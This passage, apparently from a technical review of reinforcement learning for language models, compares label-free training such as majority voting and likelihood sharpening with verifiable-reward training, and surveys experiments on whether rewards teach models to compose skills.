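In Shao and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 49.4% to 76.5% when trained with majority votes and to 78.5% when trained with true answers. Voting therefore seems to recover 27.1 of the 29.1 points gained with RLVR, or 93%.

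Measured from 72.2%, the score without the chat template, the gains shrink to 4.3 and 6.3 points, and voting recovers only 68% of the larger gain. The random reward, which had seemed to add 21.4 points, leaves the model 1.4 points below this baseline.

If L is the score after label-free training, R the score after RLVR and b the baseline, the share recovered is

(L − b) / (R − b)

When L is a little below R, lowering b brings this share closer to 1. An understated baseline therefore makes both gains look larger and the two methods look more alike. Correcting the baseline cuts RLVR's gain by more than three-quarters in this example, so an understated baseline also inflates results from training with true answers.

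The 72.2% comes from another team's evaluation, with its own settings, so these corrected figures are only illustrative. A proper correction would test all the models the same way, with the best prompt for each.

### What a fair comparison needs

- The untrained model needs a good prompt, enough tokens to finish and software that can read its answers. Researchers should choose these settings on separate problems and let the trained models have the same opportunity.
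- The test problems should be newer than the model's pretraining data, or newly generated. Leaks can also enter through the method itself, as the golden labels may have done in ICM's TruthfulQA result.
- The experiment should cover several model families, because a result on Qwen alone may depend on habits that other models lack.
- Random and format rewards should serve as controls, each with several runs. In the table at the start, true answers beat the random reward by 7.7 points and majority votes beat it by 5.7, so voting recovered about 74% of what the true answers added beyond noise. Wilson and colleagues used a random reward in a similar way, as the null in their gradient measurements.
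- Both methods should get the same compute, including the samples used for voting. TTRL draws 64 responses per question, compared with 16 in the GRPO runs of Shao and colleagues. The untrained model should also get a chance to use extra compute, for example by voting.
- The rule for stopping must not use labels. Researchers could fix the number of steps in advance or watch for a sudden drop in response length.

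Chen and colleagues reported the best test accuracy reached in 100 steps of self-questioning, for both the votes and the format control. On 500 problems, a model with 70% accuracy has a sampling error of about 2 points. If the errors were independent, the best of 20 equally good checkpoints would score almost 4 points above its true accuracy on average.

Even the more careful comparisons meet only some of these requirements. Lu and colleagues used labels to choose their checkpoints. Wilson and colleagues tested their training runs on MATH-500, and their model, Qwen3-4B-Base, can complete about a fifth of those problems from memory.

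## What task rewards add beyond sharpening

Studies that compare label-free with reward-driven training often vary the prompts, starting scores or training data as well as the reward. In April 2026, Mittal and colleagues removed most of these differences by using the same training procedure for sharpening and for a task reward, which was given for correct final answers. Sharpening helped for a while and then failed, whereas the task reward helped more and kept working. Other researchers have used artificial tasks to test whether such a reward can also teach skills that the starting model almost never shows.

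### Four objectives, one procedure

Mittal and colleagues start from the reward objective with a drift penalty described earlier. They vary the reward, the penalty and the reference distribution:

| Objective | Reward | Drift penalty | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Correctness of the final answer | None | Only correct responses |
| Sharpening | Log-probability under the starting model | None | Only the most probable response |
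| Tempered sampling | None | Distance from the power distribution | The power distribution |
| Tilted sampling | Correctness of the final answer | Distance from the power distribution | The power distribution, tilted towards correct responses |

If the exponent α is 1, the power distribution is just the starting model, and tilted sampling becomes ordinary RLVR with a drift penalty.

On the three-answer problem, ideal training on the task reward always gives the correct answer, A, while ideal sharpening always gives B. Adding a task reward with β = 1 to tempered sampling with α = 2 raises A's probability from 24% to 46%, and B's probability is then 47%.

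The team trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the MATH training problems for 500 steps, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on harder problems for 1,000 steps. All three had already been post-trained, which may have used up some of the gains available from sharpening. The results therefore show what each objective adds to post-trained models, not how much ability a base model has.

### Results on easier and harder mathematics

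The table shows single-try accuracy in per cent. "Best" means the early-stopped checkpoint, and "last" means the checkpoint at the end of training. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament.

| Model and test | Before | Sharpening, best | Sharpening, last | Task reward, best | Task reward, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 58.3 | 63.5 | 19.6 | 66.8 | 66.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 38.2 | 40.9 | 1.9 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
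| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 29.5 | 35.4 | 12.0 | 43.4 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 27.6 | 28.5 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 9.4 | 13.6 | 4.9 | 16.6 | 16.6 |

At the early-stopped checkpoints, sharpening achieved 42% of the task reward's gain on the 2024 AIME. On MATH-500, it achieved 61% of the gain for Qwen2.5-3B and only 20% for Llama. By the end of training, sharpening had made every model worse than it was before training. The early-stopped scores therefore depend on using labels to choose a checkpoint.

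Several results favour label-free sharpening. With 16 attempts per problem, the early-stopped sharpening version of Qwen3-4B solved 53.3% of the 2025 AIME and 30.0% of HMMT, compared with 48.9% and 26.7% for the version trained on task rewards. Before training, the scores were 40.0% and 21.1%. The leads are small, since 4.4 points on a 30-problem test is little more than one problem, and the task-reward model did better on the 2024 AIME. Still, there is no evidence in these results that early-stopped sharpening narrowed the range of problems the model could solve.

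Methods that don't change the weights also did well on easier problems. Qwen2.5-3B scored 69.2% on MATH-500 with beam search, which extends the few most probable partial responses at each step. The model trained on the task reward scored 66.9%. On Minerva, power sampling with α = 4 scored 30.7%, compared with 27.2% after training on the task reward.

On the harder tests, neither power sampling nor beam search was clearly better than ordinary sampling. On the 2024 AIME, power sampling scored 27.6%, beam search 30.0%, and ordinary sampling 29.5%. However, the power sampler scored only 22.4% with α = 1, where its target is the starting model itself and it should have matched ordinary sampling. Something in the software or its settings seems to have lowered its accuracy, so these results may understate what power sampling can do.

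The study did not train a model on a majority-vote reward, which had come much closer to RLVR in other experiments, but it does report majority voting without training. A vote among 16 samples from the original Qwen2.5-3B scored 66.3% on MATH-500, almost the same as a single try after task-reward training. For Qwen3-4B on the 2024 AIME, the vote scored 37.8%, against 40.9% for a single try from the final task-reward model. Voting raised the task-reward model's score to 46.7%. Voting needs 16 times as many responses for each new question, but it uses no labels and cannot collapse.

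### Why likelihood favours short responses

The bias towards short responses that Huang and colleagues found when selecting by log-probability does more damage when log-probability is the training reward.

Suppose a model gives an empty response once in a million tries and otherwise writes a 500-token solution in which each token has a probability of 0.9. The empty response has a log-probability of −13.8, while each full solution has about −52.7. Ordinary sampling almost always gives a full solution because there are about 10²³ of them. But the empty response is the most probable single response, so a model that learns to maximise log-probability will write nothing.

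Tempered sampling has the same weakness if the exponent is high. In this example, the power distribution puts nearly all its probability on the empty response with α = 2, but less than 2% with α = 1.25. In real training, Qwen3-4B also did worse with the higher exponent. After 1,000 steps of tempered sampling, it scored 22.2% on the 2024 AIME with α = 2, compared with 35.2% with α = 1.25.

Mild tempering is therefore the best evidence in this study for label-free training that lasts. By the final checkpoints, it had recovered half of the task reward's gain on the 2024 AIME, 15% on the 2025 AIME and 82% on HMMT. It didn't work as well on Llama, whose single-try accuracy on MATH-500 hardly changed while its pass@16 fell from 76.3% to 64.3%. Someone without labels would also have no obvious way to tell that an exponent of 1.25 was safe and 2 was not.

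Mittal and colleagues checked whether the collapse came from poor optimisation. During sharpening, the training reward rose steadily, responses became shorter, and validation accuracy rose and then fell. The optimisation was therefore working, but its objective was a bad one. Beam search and power sampling can do better because they have too little compute to reach the optimum of that objective. Talwar and colleagues explain the success of power samplers in the same way.

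In a further test, the model kept generating up to the token limit even after it had marked the end of its response, and all the tokens counted towards the reward, so stopping early no longer raised it. After sharpening under these conditions, Qwen2.5-3B scored 60.0% on MATH-500 instead of 19.6%, and Llama scored 44.5% instead of 1.9%. The bias towards short responses thus explains most of the collapse, but not the whole advantage of training on task reward, which scored about 6 points higher than sharpening on both models under the same conditions.

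Adding the task reward to tempering also restored stability. With α = 4 and no task reward, Llama ended at 9.2% on MATH-500. Adding the reward raised this to 34.6% with β = 0.01 and to 50.2% with β = 0.0001, which gives correctness far more weight. Combining a strong task reward with mild tempering gave the highest early-stopped score on the 2024 AIME, 47.0%. The same reward without tempering scored 45.3%, about half a problem lower.

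Training responses for Qwen3-4B were limited to 4,096 tokens, which is short for competition problems. If the tests used the same limit, part of every gain may come from learning to finish within it. That would help explain why mild tempering, which favours shorter responses, improved accuracy without any information about the correct answers.

### Teaching a model to combine functions

It is hard to tell from mathematics benchmarks whether a model has learned new skills, because nobody knows exactly what it had already learned in pretraining. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this problem by inventing the skills. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of characters, for example by removing its vowels or sorting its letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16.

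In the first stage, the researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does. The model saw a function's definition and predicted its output for a given string. They kept the correct responses, deleted the definitions from the prompts, and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so it had to recall what a function does from its name. Each example involved a single function.

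The second stage used reinforcement learning on nested calls such as func_2(func_16(x)). The reward was 1 for the correct final string and 0 otherwise, and the model was given no worked solutions. It was trained on combinations of functions from one group and tested on combinations from another, so it had already learned every function in the tests but had not been trained to combine them.

The table shows accuracy by depth, which is the number of nested functions. The second row is rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model only on its own responses that reach the correct answer.

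| Second-stage training | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25% | near 0 | near 0 |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% | – |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% | about 15% |

The model trained on single functions got about 90% of them right. Applying two in a row at that accuracy would have solved about 81% of the pairs, so mistakes on individual functions cannot explain its low score. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify responses to depth-3 problems. In more than half the cases, models that had not been successfully trained on composition ignored the nesting, for example by analysing only one function. After reinforcement learning on pairs, this error disappeared, and most remaining failures were mistakes in applying a single function.

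More sampling widened the gap between the trained and starting models on deep problems. At depth 5, a model trained on both single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 points with one sample and by about 25 points with 1,024. The gap shrank with more samples at depths 1 and 2, where the starting model solved problems fairly often when given many samples. Yuan and colleagues suggest that studies which found no new abilities had trained and tested on these easier kinds of problems.

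The skill also carried over to Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle described earlier. One model learned the basic Countdown skills through fine-tuning, then received reinforcement learning only on strings. Its accuracy on puzzles with three numbers rose from about 17% to 35%. Training on single string functions raised accuracy only to about 20%, and a model without the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

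No arm of this experiment was label-free, because rejection fine-tuning also uses correct answers to decide which responses to imitate. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn composition from a reward, but not that label-free training would have failed. A majority vote, which was not tested, would probably have started badly, because responses that apply only one function may agree on the same wrong string.

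### Do the parts need to come first?

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked which skills a model needs before a reward can teach it to combine them. They created biographies of fictional people and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B separately to recall facts from training and to use facts given in the prompt. The combined questions required both skills, such as naming the occupation of a business partner when the prompt gave one fact in the chain and the model had memorised the next.

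Fine-tuning on the combined questions gave 90.3% accuracy on familiar chains of relations but only 18.4% on chains with a relation absent from the training questions. Training on the separate skills gave 35.2% and 24.1% respectively. Reinforcement learning on 12,800 combined questions then nearly doubled the accuracy of the model trained on the separate skills. Models that had learned only one of the two skills improved much less on new chains, and models that had started from a small number of combined examples barely improved.

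The pass@k results split the same way. When the model had learned both skills separately, the reinforcement-trained version stayed well ahead of the version before reinforcement learning through 512 samples. The earlier version caught up by 32 samples when the model had learned from combined questions. Prior training can therefore affect whether a reward seems to create a skill or just make it more reliable.

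This study compared reinforcement learning with forms of supervised training on correct answers, so it too shows learning under a reward without testing a label-free alternative. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on separate skills also solved about a quarter to a third of the questions that combined them, so it already had some ability to combine the skills.

Having the component skills isn't enough if the model never has to combine them during training. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one that studied collapse) compared training on single operations with training on sequences of them. Their tasks involved data structures, which are the ways programs organize stored information. A single operation might insert a number into a list, while a sequence might insert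 one number, delete another and insert a third.

Training on single operations improved those operations but did not reliably help with sequences, whereas training on sequences improved both. The difference was largest on tasks where the model had to carry out several branches of calculation and merge their results at the end. All the models were almost perfect on the individual operations in these tasks. As the problems grew, however, the accuracy of models trained on single operations quickly fell to nearly zero on the whole task. Models trained on sequences did substantially better, though their accuracy also fell sharply.

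Part of this difficulty is that small error rates compound over many steps, so a test of single operations can miss large differences in performance on sequences. The comparison covered only different rewarded tasks and supervised fine-tuning, so it offers no evidence about label-free training.

*OMEGA* (2025) and *Select and Improve* (2026) describe similar limits of reinforcement learning in mathematics. In *OMEGA*, reinforcement learning produced strong results on isolated skills, but models that had mastered two skills usually failed on problems that needed both. The problems in *Select and Improve* chained calculations in a finite field, a number system with a limited set of elements. Even though the model could do the individual calculations, reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped only if earlier supervised training had included two-part examples.

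*Select and Improve* presents this as in tension with the string experiment. The two may be compatible, because Yuan and colleagues trained on chains of two, which their model sometimes solved. If a model never solves chains of three to five, every response scores 0 and GRPO has nothing to reinforce.

### Building harder problems from easier ones

Combining problems can also make ordinary mathematics training harder. *Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 12,000 problems. Within 50 steps, every sampled response was correct on more than half of the problems, and this share settled at about 75%. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from such problems, so the researchers joined them in pairs in which the model had to solve one problem to get a number needed for the other.

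In one example, the first problem is to find the sum of the solutions of |2n − 7| = 3, which is 7. The second is an algebra problem containing the number 1. In the combined problem, X is the first answer, and Y replaces the 1 and is defined as 6 less than X. The final answer is still the answer to the second problem.

The table shows average accuracy on four difficult mathematics benchmarks after GRPO on the original problems and after GRPO on the same number of combined problems.

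| Starting model | Original problems | Combined problems |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 16.6% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 19.1% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 25.7% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 15.5% | 30.1% |

The 30-billion-parameter model had a very large gain, but its score with the original problems was lower than the 4-billion-parameter model's. That run probably went badly for some other reason, so the other models' gains of 2 to 5 points are a better guide. Moving the 4-billion-parameter model from single problems to pairs and then to groups of three raised its score by more, to 26.3%.

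This method needs more labels than ordinary RLVR in one respect, because the software needs the first answer to write the link between X and Y. The main comparison includes other ways of making labelled training problems but no label-free method. It also measures accuracy after training, not what the starting model could do with thousands of samples. The results show that combined problems are a good source of reward, but not whether the trained models learned anything new.

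### Composing labels without an answer key

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a label-free version of these experiments. The method has a model answer each part of a long problem separately and combines the answers into a training label, instead of training the model on its answer to the whole problem. In one task, which required a chain of text-processing commands, the model predicted a command for each step, and software joined the commands without checking the complete chain against an answer key.

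In one experiment, Qwen3.5-2B was first trained with correct answers on 119 individual commands, then put through three rounds of self-training on chains of two to four commands. Training on the model's own complete answers made little progress. With composed labels, accuracy averaged 88% on chains of two to six commands, including lengths not used in training. Accuracy fell to 46% when none of the commands in a chain had appeared in the combined training examples, even though the model had learned each one separately.

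Composed labels also improved answers to questions that require several facts, where direct self-training again made little progress. In the first round, 45% of the labels were correct for a 2-billion-parameter model and 65% for a 9-billion-parameter model, and the smaller model gained the least.

Shin and colleagues give a simple condition for when composed labels are better than a model's direct answers:

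ε + ξ < d

ε is the chance that at least one part is wrong, ξ is the chance that the combination would be wrong even if all the parts were right, and d is the model's error rate when it answers the whole problem directly. Suppose a problem has five parts and the model gets each one wrong 5% of the time. Then ε is at most 25%. If the rule for combining the parts is always valid, ξ is 0, and composed labels are better than direct answers whenever d is above 25%.

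Both kinds of error occurred in practice. In a grid-navigation task, a starting model with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms reached 80.9% on routes through 2 to 13 rooms, while one with 79.9% reached only 19.4%. In an addition task, labels made by joining the sums of separate blocks of digits were wrong when one block carried into the next. Training on these labels without removing the wrong ones raised accuracy at first and then lowered it.

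The researchers also used the string functions of Yuan and colleagues, with a small Transformer that had learned chains of one and two operations. When reinforcement learning began directly on chains of five, the model never produced a correct response, so it never earned a reward. After brief training on composed labels, only 77% of which were correct, the model improved steadily with the same reinforcement learning. Here, the self-generated labels allowed the model to start learning from the task reward, but its later progress still depended on that reward.

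These experiments show that a model can learn to solve harder problems without being given their answers. They still depend on outside information, because people supplied correct examples of the simple parts, the way to split each problem and the rule for combining the answers. A nested function is already written as separate parts, but finding the right parts of an ordinary mathematics problem may be most of the difficulty.

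### A new ability, or an old one made reliable?

Yuan and colleagues define a new skill as a strategy that combines existing abilities to solve problems the model previously could not, so composition counts as new. Their best evidence is that the trained model's lead at depth 5 grew with more samples, and that what it learned helped on a different task. The starting model knew every function but could not solve deep problems at any practical sampling budget. Most people would say that someone who learns long division has learned something, even if they could already do each step.

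The reward may have elicited an ability Llama already had. Supervised training had taught it the string functions, and it had surely seen nested function calls in its pretraining text. The first stage fine-tuned it on more than 100,000 examples with only one function each, which may have taught it to ignore nesting. If so, the reward partly restored an ability that the earlier training had suppressed. A good control would give the original Llama the function definitions and nested calls in its prompt. If it could already combine the functions, the experiment would be weaker evidence for a new skill.

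Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoid this objection by controlling pretraining. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, they pretrained a small Transformer on rules for rewriting strings, one rule at a time. For example, one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a", so together they reduce "bae" to "a" in two steps. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on problems too long to solve one step at a time within the token limit. The reward depended only on the format and the final symbol.

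The model learned shortcuts, such as rewriting "bae" as "a" in a single step, and reused them on other problems. The pretrained model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts at each, so its average success rate on them was probably below 1 in 11,000. After reinforcement learning, the model could find solutions within 16 attempts. Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first but then levelled off. It produced many invalid shortcuts because it trains the model to imitate everything in a successful response, while GRPO also lowers the probability of steps that are common in failed responses.

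Even this result is consistent with the view that reinforcement learning reweights responses. Each update can strengthen only what the current policy samples, but after thousands of updates the policy may sample responses that the original model almost never would. The model also practised on easier problems, where early successes could have strengthened parts of the shortcuts it found later. If elicitation means any reweighting of possible responses, the whole process counts as elicitation, but then almost nothing a language model learns from its own samples could count as new.

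For a comparison with label-free methods, what guided the search matters more. In both experiments, training selected combinations of known steps by whether the final answer was correct. The model's own votes or confidence might not have selected the same combinations, even if the model already had the steps. Composed labels can also select them, but only when somebody can specify how the steps fit together.

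A single score also may not show which combinations a model has learned. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tracks the shapes of the expressions that models wrote for Countdown. Models trained with reinforcement learning generalised to puzzles with more numbers and to expression shapes absent from training. However, they learned balanced expressions before long, uneven chains, and some of the uneven shapes remained difficult. The same model may therefore seem to have learned a general skill when tested on one set of problems and only a few patterns when tested on another.

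### The scale of the evidence

The direct comparison by Mittal and colleagues used models of 3 and 4 billion parameters. The string experiment used 8 billion, the study of separate skills up to 3 billion, and the data-structure study 4 to 8 billion. *Composition-RL* used models of up to 30 billion, but its largest model uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token. Most of the tasks in these studies have one short answer that a program can check.

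Long tasks for AI agents, which may involve hundreds of actions and information that arrives along the way, could make task rewards either less or more important relative to sharpening. A more capable model may already be able to combine more skills, leaving less to learn from the reward. But longer tasks also give small errors more chances to accumulate, and tool results can supply information that sharpening cannot. He and colleagues' pilot study gives preliminary evidence that training on separate skills also transfers poorly to combined tasks in tool use, but it compares only kinds of rewarded training, so it doesn't show how a label-free method would perform.
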